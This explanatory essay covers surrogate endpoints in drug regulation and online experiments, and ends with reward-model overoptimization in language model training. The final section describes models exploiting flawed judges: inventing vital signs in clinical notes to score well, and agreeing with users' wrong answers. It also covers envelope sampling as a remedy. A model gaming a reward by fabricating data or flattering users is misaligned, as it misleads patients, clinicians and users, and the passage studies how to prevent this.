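Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, or to start within a set time afterwards. Companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency could now withdraw drugs "more quickly" (Medical Xpress, 2024).

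Regulators have good reason to require that confirmatory trials start early. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs whose confirmatory trials were already running at accelerated approval took a median of 2.8 years to reach regular approval, compared with 5.6 years for the rest. Companies may start early when they have a better drug, which would explain some of the difference. But once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get it. The maker of idelalisib gave up its approvals for two lymphoma uses in 2022 because it could not recruit enough patients to confirm the drug's benefit.

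### The position in 2026

In draft guidance from August 2025, the FDA recommended that randomized cancer trials include a plan to check whether the drug increases deaths, even when survival is not the main endpoint. A trial that is too small to prove a survival benefit may still reveal a serious harm, as CAST did after ten months.

A trial in myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, helps explain the policy. AACR's *Looking Beyond Overall Survival* describes the trial, BELLINI, which added venetoclax to standard treatment. Patients on venetoclax were more likely to respond and less likely to have detectable cancer cells left, and they went longer before their disease progressed. But at an interim analysis 41 of 194 patients on venetoclax had died, compared with 11 of 97 on placebo, and the FDA suspended enrolment in 2019. The gap narrowed with longer follow-up.

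Yet the FDA has since accepted minimal residual disease, one of the measurements that misled in BELLINI. It is the small number of cancer cells that sensitive tests can still find after treatment. In April 2024 the agency's advisers voted unanimously that this measurement could support accelerated approval in myeloma. The evidence that patients without residual disease do better was strong, but the trial-level associations were only weak to moderate. The vote is defensible because myeloma patients now often live for many years, and companies must still run trials to confirm the benefit. Using residual disease as a basis for regular approval would be much harder to defend.

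The next candidate surrogate is tumour DNA in the blood. Friends of Cancer Research pooled data from more than 20 trials and found that patients whose tumour DNA fell lived longer, but the trial-level association with survival was weak, perhaps because control patients later switched to the new drugs. Clearing the DNA predicted effects on progression-free survival (R² about 0.77), which is itself a surrogate. An FDA official at the February meeting said that tumour DNA could not yet support approval by itself.

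Outside cancer, the FDA qualified bone mineral density as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials in December 2025. The effort began in 2013 and used existing data. The Institute for Progress counts only four other surrogates in the same programme. The fluoride trials showed that bone mineral density is a reliable surrogate only if the drug produces normal bone.

*Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review*, which the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy prepared for a workshop in July 2026, found that companies were still unsure what evidence the FDA would want. It proposed that the FDA publish worked examples, including surrogates that later trials did not support.

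### The cost of waiting and the cost of error

A regulator who demands survival data before approving a good drug lets some patients die who could have lived. Suppose a drug prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients if its surrogate is right, and causes 47 if it is wrong, which is about the excess seen in CAST. If p is the probability that the surrogate is right, early use breaks even when:

10p = 47(1 − p)

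This gives p = 47/57, or about 82 percent. A regulator less sure than that would save more lives by waiting for the trial.

The answer depends heavily on how bad the error would be.

| If the surrogate is wrong, the drug | Early use breaks even at |
|---|---|
| causes 47 deaths per 1,000 | 82% |
| causes 10 deaths per 1,000 | 50% |
| causes 1 death per 1,000 | 9% |
| has no effect on deaths | any probability above zero |

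The last row ignores side effects and expense, but it shows why "no benefit shown" and "harm shown" have to be counted separately. Suppose 40 percent of a group of drugs prevent 10 deaths per 1,000 patients, 56 percent have no effect, and 4 percent cause 47 deaths per 1,000. Using the whole group early would prevent about 2 deaths per 1,000 patients overall, even though most of the drugs fail. If the harmful share rose above 8.5 percent and the helpful share stayed at 40 percent, early use would cause more deaths than it prevented.

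The break-even probability also depends on how long a harmful drug stays on sale. Suppose the same number of patients take the first drug each year and a confirmatory trial would take three years. If the drug works, approving it early adds three years of benefit. If it does harm but stays on sale for six years because the trial is late or the withdrawal is slow, the break-even probability rises from 82 to 90 percent. If the trial's safety board detects the harm within a year, the probability falls from 82 to 61 percent. Fast confirmation therefore makes it reasonable to accept weaker surrogates.

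In an estimate of this kind for cancer, Naci and colleagues found that early access to the 90 indications gave about 179,000 Medicare patients a total of 76,164 extra years of life, or an average of about five months each. Three indications, for melanoma and lung cancer, provided 68 percent of the gain. The 31,000 breast cancer patients gained an average of about 19 days, and lymphoma patients as a group lost life-years.

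Judged by survival alone, early access to cancer drugs seems to have done more good than harm. It cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that US assessors usually consider good value. The estimate leaves out how side effects affected patients' quality of life.

### The case for using surrogates more

Counting bad approvals misses the drugs that nobody develops because the trials would take too long. A 2015 study by Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, cited by the Institute for Progress, compared blood cancers with solid tumours. The FDA relied on surrogates for 92 percent of approvals in blood cancers and 53 percent in solid tumours, and blood cancers received 112 percent more private research investment. Companies also preferred to study late-stage cancers, where patients die soon enough for a trial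 to count deaths. The economists estimated that US patients diagnosed with cancer in a single year lost about 890,000 years of life because of this bias. The estimate assumes that more research into early cancers would have been about as productive as research elsewhere, but even a tenth of that loss would exceed the gain that Naci and colleagues found for early access.

This problem is worse for preventive drugs. The Duke Clinical Research Institute's *From Survival to Significance* points out that a trial of a preventive drug in healthy people could need decades of follow-up. Without a surrogate, it may not be realistic to run a trial of such a drug.

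The best version of this argument is for better surrogates as well as more of them. The Institute for Progress complains that old, weak surrogates stay in use because the FDA once accepted them, while new ones face years of scrutiny. The Duke institute gives the example of a slower decline in kidney function, which is very strongly associated with less kidney failure across many treatments. The FDA accepts it only in selected studies, yet progression-free survival is widely used despite a much weaker association with survival. A validated surrogate benefits every company, so no single company has much reason to pay for validation, and the Institute for Progress wants collective funding for it.

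Dawoud and colleagues reply that surrogates often save only a modest amount of time, and that in cancer they shortened drug development by about 11 months on average. They would reserve surrogates for chronic diseases in which the outcome takes a very long time to appear, and would give patients who have run out of options access to experimental drugs before approval. They also doubt that stricter rules discourage research. After the FDA asked makers of diabetes drugs in 2008 to study their drugs' effects on heart attacks and strokes, companies kept developing new ones, and one of the resulting trials showed that empagliflozin saves lives.

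The two camps agree about slowly progressing diseases with a surrogate that many trials support. They disagree about drugs that work in a new way, for which no earlier trials can show whether the surrogate will predict how patients fare. Early approval for these drugs is easiest to defend when the disease is quickly fatal, no other treatment exists, and a trial that measures deaths is already recruiting.

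## When is it sound to optimize a prediction of a long-term outcome?

Economists and online companies face the same delay as drug regulators, but they often have many early measurements of each person, and some companies also have thousands of past experiments. They can combine the measurements into a surrogate index, a statistical prediction of the long-term outcome, and use it to judge a treatment or choose who should receive it. Choosing by the index is sound if the index ranks the available actions correctly for each kind of person. This is plausible when the actions resemble those tested in earlier experiments, and much less plausible when a search can find new ways to raise the prediction.

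### How to build a surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment that records who received a treatment and participants' early measurements, but has not run long enough to record the long-term outcome. The second comes from older records that contain the same early measurements and the long-term outcome, but not who was treated.

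Suppose a school district has randomly assigned some pupils to smaller classes and wants to know the effect on graduation years later. It has test scores in mathematics and reading. The method has three steps:

1. In the older records, fit a model that predicts graduation from the two scores and from background traits such as family income. This model is the surrogate index.
2. Use it to predict graduation for every pupil in the experiment.
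3. Subtract the average prediction in ordinary classes from the average in small classes.

In the simplest version, each score has a fixed weight. For example, each extra point in mathematics might predict a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading a rate 0.3 percentage points higher. If small classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the estimated effect on the graduation rate is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6 percentage points.

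The estimate is correct on average under three assumptions. Let T be the treatment, S the early measurements, X the background traits, Y the outcome and G the dataset a person belongs to. Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes the same person would have with and without the treatment, and S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding early measurements.

- **No confounding of treatment:** T ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X in the experiment. Among people with the same background, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how they would fare. Randomization guarantees this.
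- **Surrogacy:** T ⊥ Y | S, X in the experiment. This is the Prentice criterion with background traits added, and it fails if the treatment affects the outcome outside the measurements.
- **Comparability:** G ⊥ Y | S, X. People with the same measurements and background have the same range of outcomes in the old data and the new. Every combination of measurements in the experiment must also be possible in the older records.

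The two datasets cannot reveal whether these assumptions hold, because nobody in them has both a recorded treatment and a recorded outcome.

Surrogacy is more plausible with several measurements than with one. Schooling may raise earnings through mathematical, verbal and social skills, and a mathematics score captures only the first of these. Two exams also measure the same skill less noisily than one. Athey and colleagues add the example of a company that judges advertisements by clicks, because people who clicked on its earlier, informative advertisements often went on to buy. A clickbait advertisement would get clicks without making anyone want the product, but it would look less successful if the company also measured time spent on its website.

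### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tried the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and followed them for 36 quarters (nine years). Athey and colleagues withheld the later Riverside results from the method. They used 13,725 people from three other Californian sites as the older records, ignoring who had been treated there. The true effect in Riverside was a 6.4-percentage-point increase in the average employment rate over the nine years.

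| Quarters of Riverside data used | Average effect on employment so far | Surrogate index's estimate for all 36 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

Riverside's programme urged people to take any job, so employment rose quickly and the advantage later shrank. Assuming that the effect in the first six quarters would last would have overestimated the programme's benefit by more than 80 percent. The index came close because the other sites' records showed how well early employment predicts later employment.

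This was an easier task than predicting survival from a heart recording because the outcome, average employment over all 36 quarters, included the six quarters already used to compute the index. Those six quarters accounted for about 30 percent of the programme's total effect.

With the hidden results restored, Athey and colleagues could test the assumptions. After adjustment for one quarter's measurements, employment was still 5.2 points higher among treated residents, so the surrogacy assumption failed. After adjustment for six quarters' measurements, the difference was only 0.4 points and could easily have been due to chance. The comparability assumption failed even with six quarters, because employment was about 1.1 points lower among Riverside residents than among people elsewhere with the same measurements. The estimate was still accurate, possibly because a gap that is the same for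 treated and untreated residents cancels out when the two groups are compared.

Most of the apparent precision came from the surrogacy assumption. Without it, six quarters of data would have been compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

### From measuring effects to choosing actions

A newspaper that can offer discounts wants to know which subscribers should get one. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, studied this problem. Here a policy, written π, assigns an action to each person according to their traits. Its value V(π) is the average long-term outcome if everyone receives the action that the policy assigns. Let Ṽ(π) be the average value of the surrogate index under the same policy. They proved that under the three assumptions above:

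Ṽ(π) = V(π) for every policy π

A policy's value is an average of outcomes under the actions it assigns. Because the index predicts each of these averages correctly, the policy with the highest predicted value also has the best real outcomes on average.

A weaker condition is enough for choosing the best policy. Let τ(x) be the true effect of one action compared with another on people with traits x, and τ̃(x) the effect according to the index. The best policy is the same if:

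sign(τ̃(x)) = sign(τ(x)) for every x and every pair of actions

The index can misjudge how much a discount helps, provided it is right about whether the discount helps. Here are two invented indices, with the effect of a discount on long-term revenue per subscriber:

| Subscribers | True effect | Index A | Index B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New readers | +$30 | +$5 | +$28 |
| Loyal readers | −$4 | −$60 | +$1 |

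Index A is badly wrong about both groups but leads to the best policy, giving discounts only to new readers. Index B is never wrong by more than $5, but using it means giving loyal readers discounts too, which loses $4 per loyal reader.

Regret is the true difference in outcome between the best action and the chosen one, averaged over everyone. Index B's mistake causes little regret because an error of $5 can reverse the sign of an effect only where the true effect is smaller than $5. In general, the loss for one person cannot exceed the index's error in comparing the best action with the chosen one. Small errors about every action can therefore cause only a small loss, but a large error about a single action can cause a large loss if it makes that action look best.

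Researchers can also fit an index to the effects of actions rather than to the outcomes. The methods in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (2026) choose the combination of measurements that minimizes the error in the estimated treatment effect for each kind of person. The best of these methods beat the alternatives in simulations and on data from one real experiment.

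### Discounts at the Boston Globe

Yang and colleagues tested their approach at the *Boston Globe*, which wanted to keep its digital subscribers. In August 2018 the newspaper randomly selected 806 of about 45,000 subscribers, with higher odds for those who seemed likely to cancel. It cut their price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The index predicted three-year revenue from each subscriber's payments and reading over the next six months, including how many articles they read in each of 20 sections of the website.

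The resulting policy offered the discount to 21 percent of subscribers. It did not just pick those most likely to cancel, and some subscribers with a very low risk of cancelling received the discount at an even higher rate. A discount will not necessarily keep a subscriber who is likely to cancel.

A second experiment, in July 2019, covered about 95,000 subscribers and tested six actions: a thank-you email, a $20 gift card and four discounts. The best policy according to the index left 23 percent of subscribers alone, sent only the email to 25 percent, and gave nearly all the rest one of the two smallest discounts.

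| | Predicted gain per subscriber over three years | 95% confidence interval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | $40 | $10 to $75 | $1.7 million |
| Second experiment | $30 | $12 to $50 | $2.8 million |

These gains are relative to offering nothing, and they are predictions from the index, because three years had not yet passed. If the index overvalued an action, it would have made that action look better than it was and also inflated the estimated gain from choosing it.

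Yang and colleagues therefore checked this separately once 18 months of actual revenue from the first experiment were available. They compared a policy chosen using an index that predicted 18-month revenue with a policy learned from the real figures. The index's policy earned $8 less per subscriber, with a confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more, and the two policies treated 72 percent of subscribers the same way. When the index used at least two months of data, its policies clearly earned more real revenue than offering nothing. One month was too short, probably because the discount lasted eight weeks and nobody had yet reacted to the price going back up.

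Policies that maximized revenue over the first one to six months, without an index, did not detectably beat offering nothing. A discount immediately loses money on everyone who would have stayed anyway, while the gain from those it persuades to stay comes later.

The check is encouraging but imprecise. The data are consistent with a loss of $24, which would be serious relative to gains of this size.

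The newspaper also kept some randomness in the second experiment. The researchers relearned the policy on many random resamples of the data and set each subscriber's chance of treatment to the share of resamples that recommended it. Clear cases nearly always got the recommended action, and doubtful ones were split between treatment and no treatment. This provided new evidence about each choice and a way to detect changes in how subscribers responded. Yang and colleagues found some signs of such a change between the experiments, so they learned the next policy from the newer data only.

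### When something unmeasured drives both

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) separates two conditions for surrogacy. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome must pass through the measurements, and nothing hidden may influence both the measurements and the outcome. Adding measurements helps meet the first condition but doesn't necessarily help with the second.

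Their example is a streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. Suppose an extra hour of viewing a week raises the renewal rate by 1 percentage point, but in the company's records each extra hour is associated with a 4-point higher rate, because the heaviest viewers have the most free time. If a new feature adds two hours of viewing a week, the index predicts a rise of 8 points, but the actual rise is 2. Counting programmes watched or days of use would not necessarily correct this, since free time affects those too.

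Past experiments can, because random assignment balanced free time between their groups, apart from chance. If features that added one, two and three hours of viewing raised renewals by 1, 2 and 3 points, the company can conclude that an hour is worth 1 point. Formally, Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates*, look for a function h of the measurements that satisfies:

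E[Y − h(S) | A] = 0

Here A is the experimental group a user belonged to, so h must match the average outcome in every group. Medical researchers use the same idea when they compare a treatment's effects on a surrogate with its effects on survival across many trials.

Chance imbalances still cause trouble when the experiments have small effects, as most do online. If one group happens to include people with more free time, both its viewing and its renewals will be higher even if the feature did nothing. Let v be the variance of the features' true effects on viewing and e the variance due to chance. A simple line fitted through the experiments then has a slope of about:

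(1 × v + 4 × e) / (v + e)

If v and e are equal, the company will conclude that an hour is worth 2.5 points. More experiments of the same size do not help, because each has the same imbalance on average.

The solution is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves. Let S₁ and S₂ be an experiment's effect on viewing in each half, and Y₂ its effect on renewals in the second half. The value of an hour is then:

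sum of (S₁ × Y₂) / sum of (S₁ × S₂)

with both sums taken over all the experiments. An accidental surplus of free time in one half has no connection with the other half, so its influence averages out as experiments accumulate.

This correction assumes that an extra hour of viewing is worth about the same to users with little free time as to those with plenty. The hypothetical rhythm drug described earlier violates this assumption, since a normal rhythm was vital to vulnerable patients and almost irrelevant to hardy ones. The correction also assumes that the new feature affects renewals in the same ways the old ones did. It can account for some effects that don't go through viewing, but only if other measurements track them.

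An organization without past experiments may be able to use indirect measures of the hidden cause. For a job training programme, *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) suggests using test scores from before the training, which reflect ability, and surveys of motivation from afterwards. On data from the US Job Corps programme, this method came close to the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased. It still relies on the assumption that the treatment has no effect outside the measurements.

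Once outcomes are known for some people, researchers can hedge against a failure of surrogacy. In *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026) start with an estimate that does not assume surrogacy. They switch only if an estimate that assumes it has a smaller estimated total error, counting both bias and noise.

### What online companies do

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the experience of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities, who met that year to compare it. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. Most experiments last between three days and three months, but the companies care about results over quarters or years.

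Many of the specialists were sceptical of complex indices. They found it hard to improve on an early measurement of the outcome itself, such as the first week's activity as a predictor of activity over six months. Managers also lose trust in a prediction when nobody can explain why it changed.

The most detailed public check comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days, for 1,098 new versions of the service in 200 experiments. They report that the two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 percent of the time. That sounds better than it is, because 79 percent of the 63-day results showed no clear effect, and a rule that always answered "no clear effect" would have agreed with those. (Agreement must also have been a little lower than 95 percent,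 since 86.5 percent of the predictions showed no clear effect.)

The launch figures are more useful. Of the versions Netflix would have launched by following the index, 79 percent were clear successes at 63 days. Netflix would have launched 65 percent of all the clear successes and none of the clearly harmful versions. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53 percent more experiments to make up for the missed successes, but that running tests for two weeks instead of two months would allow up to four times as many. All the experiments changed how Netflix personalizes its service, so the results may not apply to other kinds of changes, such as changes in price.

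The specialists agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short and the long run. But Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, and they describe several reversals:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Facebook stopped penalizing clickbait and similar content for some users | Activity rose after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
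| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time fell 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |
| Bing made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

All four involve the quality of what users see. Low-quality content can hold attention at first and drive people away later, so early activity is least reliable for judging changes to a service's quality. The group also named games where aggressive charging raises revenue until the players leave.

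Predictions from non-experimental data did worse than those from experiments. In a 21-month experiment, Pandora, a music service, varied how many advertisements listeners heard. Researchers tried to estimate the same long-term effects from non-experimental data with several statistical methods, and some estimates had the wrong sign.

Companies mostly check whether an index leads to the same decisions as the real outcome, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect. A shortage of long experiments limits even that check. Companies end most experiments on features with very large effects early, whether those effects are good or bad, so the remaining long experiments mainly test features with moderate effects. An index can also look more certain than it should. In the GAIN test, the index's margin of error was half that of the direct estimate, but the calculation assumes that surrogacy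 and comparability hold.

### Searching for the highest score

A surrogate index can be reliable for judging one treatment and misleading when someone uses it to pick the best of thousands. Suppose a company tests many policies that all have a true gain of zero, and chance gives each estimate a standard error of $10. Any one estimate is right on average, but the highest is not, because the company picks it partly for its luck. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, write this bias, known as the winner's curse, as a sum over the options k:

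bias = Σ P(k wins) × (average score of k when it wins − true value of k)

An option tends to win when its score is too high, so the terms in brackets are usually positive. The bias grows with the number of options:

| Policies compared | Average score of the winner, if every true gain is zero | Chance of including a policy with a 1-in-1,000 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $15 | 1% |
| 100 | $25 | 10% |
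| 1,000 | $32 | 63% |
| 10,000 | $39 | over 99.9% |

Measuring the winner on fresh data removes the part of the bias that comes from luck. Chou and colleagues divide each experiment's users into several parts, choose the winner using all but one part, and measure its results in the part left out. They repeat this until each part has been left out once. The resulting estimate is slightly too low because the company chooses with less data than it really has. They used the method on 123 past Netflix experiments to compare rules for choosing which version to launch. One new rule would have raised the total gain in the company's main long-term measure by an estimated 33 percent, and Netflix adopted it.

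Errors in the index itself are harder to remove. If the index overvalues gift cards, it will overvalue them again in a new group of subscribers, so finding the mistake requires measuring the real outcome.

A search can still help despite such errors. Suppose that policies' true gains follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $10, and that the index's errors are independent of those gains and follow the same curve. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 policies will have a score of about $35 and a true gain of about $18. With 10,000 policies, these rise to about $54 and $27. Searching more policies widens the gap between the winner's score and its true gain, but it also increases the true gain.

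The danger comes from rare, large errors. Suppose one policy in 1,000 exploits a flaw that adds $200 to its score and makes customers $50 worse off. Someone who compares ten policies will almost never encounter one, as the last column of the table shows, but someone who compares 10,000 almost certainly will, and it will get the highest score. One specialist at the 2026 meeting gave a realistic example. Past experiments might show that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If a team then sent users a notification every seven days, it would raise day-7 activity without producing the change in habits that had linked it to day-60 activity.

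The theorem that the index's best policy is also the best for the outcome applies to policies that choose from a fixed list of actions, each of which the experiment has tried on randomly chosen people. The *Boston Globe* had seven actions, including doing nothing, so the index had to be right about only those seven, however many targeting rules the newspaper compared. An AI sales agent can write messages that no salesperson has ever sent, and the surrogacy assumption has to hold for each of them. Its developers could limit the search to conversations that resemble those in the records, then assign some customers at random to the new version and wait a year to see whether they renew before letting the agent move further from the recorded conversations.

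## What happens when a language model is trained on an imperfect predictor?

Training a language model on a predicted reward is a search through everything the model could write, including text unlike anything in the predictor's records. This usually helps at first, but if training continues, the model can end up writing mostly text that the predictor overrates, even if such text was so rare before training that an ordinary test of the predictor would have missed it. Researchers have measured this many times with imperfect judges of quality, but hardly ever with predictors of outcomes that take months to arrive.

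### How training changes the odds of each output

A language model gives every possible output a probability. Developers usually train it to raise its average score, minus a penalty for moving far from the original model. They measure the distance with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the original one, and it is zero if nothing has changed. If π is the original model, f the score and μ a candidate for the new model, training looks for the μ that maximizes:

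(average of f under μ) − KL(μ, π) / β

Here β is the optimization pressure, and a higher β means a weaker penalty. The solution multiplies each output's original probability by an exponential of its score:

π_f(x) = π(x) × e^(β × f(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is to substitute the formula into the objective, which gives (log Z − KL(μ, π_f)) / β. This is largest when μ and π_f are the same, because their KL divergence is zero only then.

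If one output scores a point higher than another, training therefore multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by e^β, however rare the first was before training. This factor is about 148 when β is 5 and 22,000 when β is 10. Real training takes a limited number of steps, so it only approximates the formula.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to show how training on a predictor that looks accurate can ruin a model. In one version of the example, 1 output in 1,000 is bad, with a true value of −1, but the predictor scores it +1. All other outputs are worth 0 and the predictor scores them correctly, so its mean squared error is only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004. Training raises the share of bad outputs from 0.1 percent to 12.9 percent at a pressure of 5, and to 95.7 percent at a pressure of 10. Testing the predictor on ordinary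 outputs can easily miss the error, since a random sample of 500 has a 61 percent chance of containing no bad outputs.

The low error makes this predictor look better than it is, because scoring every output 0 would give an even lower error, 0.001, and do no harm. But the same thing can happen with an informative predictor. Suppose half of the ordinary outputs are worth 0 and half are worth 1, and the predictor scores them all correctly. One output in 1,000 is worth −1 but scores 2. The correlation between predictions and true values is 0.98.

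| Optimization pressure | Share of bad outputs | Average predicted value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 1.22 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 97.8% | 1.98 | −0.96 |

Training first brings a real improvement by shifting probability from mediocre outputs to good ones. Bad outputs start with a tiny share but grow faster because they score higher. Beyond a pressure of about 3, their harm outweighs the gains from training, even though the predicted value rises throughout.

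### Labelling what a trained model would write

An obvious remedy is to have experts check some outputs and then correct the predictor. Developers often take these outputs from the current model, which in the example almost never produces the ones that matter. Dandapanthula and colleagues asked which outputs the experts should check instead. They proved that the loss from training on a corrected predictor, compared with training on the true reward, is at most:

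(β / 2) × C × V

V is the variance of the predictor's remaining errors in the checked sample. C, the coverage factor, is the largest ratio of how often a trained model might produce an output to how often the sample includes it. In the first example, at a pressure of 10, the trained model produces bad outputs 957 times as often as the original model. A small error measured on ordinary outputs therefore guarantees little about the error on the trained model's outputs.

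Their remedy, envelope sampling, makes C as small as possible in the worst case. It assumes that the true reward lies within some distance of the current predictor. For each output, it finds the highest probability that the output could have in a model trained on any reward within that distance, and it samples outputs in proportion to those probabilities. In practice a developer can:

1. train a temporary copy of the model on the uncorrected predictor;
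2. sample outputs from the copy, keeping those it rarely produces more often than those it produces all the time;
3. ask experts to label the sample, and correct the predictor; and
4. train the original model on the corrected predictor.

The temporary copy finds outputs that the predictor overrates. The extra weight on rare outputs addresses the opposite mistake, in which the predictor underrates good outputs and the copy has stopped producing them.

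Envelope sampling can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose there are 100 different bad outputs with a combined probability of 0.001, and that correcting one has no effect on the others. Finding all of them takes about 520 labels on average even if every labeled output is bad, and about 520,000 if the labels come from ordinary outputs. With enough optimization pressure, envelope sampling needs at most about 1,500 labels for a 95 percent chance of finding them all.

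### Invented vital signs and agreeable answers

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. A second model scored the notes for completeness, including whether they recorded vital signs such as pulse and temperature. In one transcript the doctor said only that the vital signs looked "completely normal". The small model invented five readings for the note, including a blood pressure of 120/80 and a heart rate of 72, and the second model gave the note 18 points out of 18.

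Such notes were rare before training. The researchers labelled eight notes from the original model or eight from the envelope sample, and a stronger model used them to rewrite the scoring instructions. They then trained the original model to prefer notes that the new instructions scored highly.

| After 128 training steps | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
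| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Scoring corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Scoring corrected with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage but did not clearly improve the notes, since the gain of 0.007 is well within the margin of error. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used other models and a single training run, training on the uncorrected score raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 0.8 to 22 percent. The share was 17 percent after correction with ordinary notes and 0.2 percent after correction with envelope notes, but 65 percent of notes in the envelope group still contained some substantive invention.

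Labelling the temporary copy's notes without reweighting did about as well as envelope sampling. After 64 steps, 29 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs when the labels came from ordinary notes, compared with 4 under envelope sampling and 1 under the simpler method. The clinical result is therefore good evidence for checking what an optimized model writes, but not for choosing envelope sampling over the simpler method. Envelope sampling did better in a simulation where the predictor overrated four bad outputs by different amounts, because the temporary copy kept producing only the most overrated one.

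The main weakness of the clinical experiment is that a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged quality in place of physicians. It may share blind spots with the models it assessed. Each group also had only three training runs, and most of the researchers worked or interned at Abridge AI, which sells software for writing clinical notes.

In a second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after a user suggested a wrong answer. Because the researchers gave it the relevant facts, it chose the wrong answer only 3.1 percent of the time. Telling the judge to reward agreement with the user raised the error rate to 37.7 percent at a pressure of 4. After 256 labels, the error was still 33.5 percent when the labels came from ordinary answers, but 2.1 percent with envelope sampling. Labelling all 116 answers at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from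 the original model.

These figures follow closely from the experiment's design. Each question had only two possible answers, the researchers had built the flaw into the judge, and they calculated the effect of training from the exponential formula without training a model. The experiment confirms that applying the formula to a real model's probabilities can do great damage, but it provides no evidence about how often real judges have such flaws.

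### How true reward rises and then falls

Researchers had already seen this pattern in reward models that predict human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it at OpenAI using models from the GPT-3 era. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated the judgments of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as correct. This model chose the better reply in each of many pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then optimized a language model's replies to score well on the small models and tracked how the large model scored them.

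They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The true score R, measured relative to the original model, closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

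The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Best-of-n sampling would rarely get that far. If the peak came at 1,000 replies, the gain would disappear only at about 50 billion replies, assuming the formula still held. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced.

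Larger reward models and more training data both raised the peak true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its true score peaked at nearly the same distance from the original model. Penalizing KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the true score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

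If the predictor's errors followed a bell curve and were independent of quality, as in the earlier example of a company comparing 10,000 policies, the true score would rise more slowly but would not fall. Something else must therefore explain the fall, such as outputs that are both bad and overrated.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in training methods that have no separate reward model. It also reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Discouraging long answers, which often score well without being better, did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

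How far should a developer go with a given amount of data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once the KL divergence from the original model (K) exceeds the natural log of the number of comparisons (log M), moving further from that model cannot raise the limit and risks making the true reward worse. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this threshold by only about 2.3 units of KL divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by about 40 percent.

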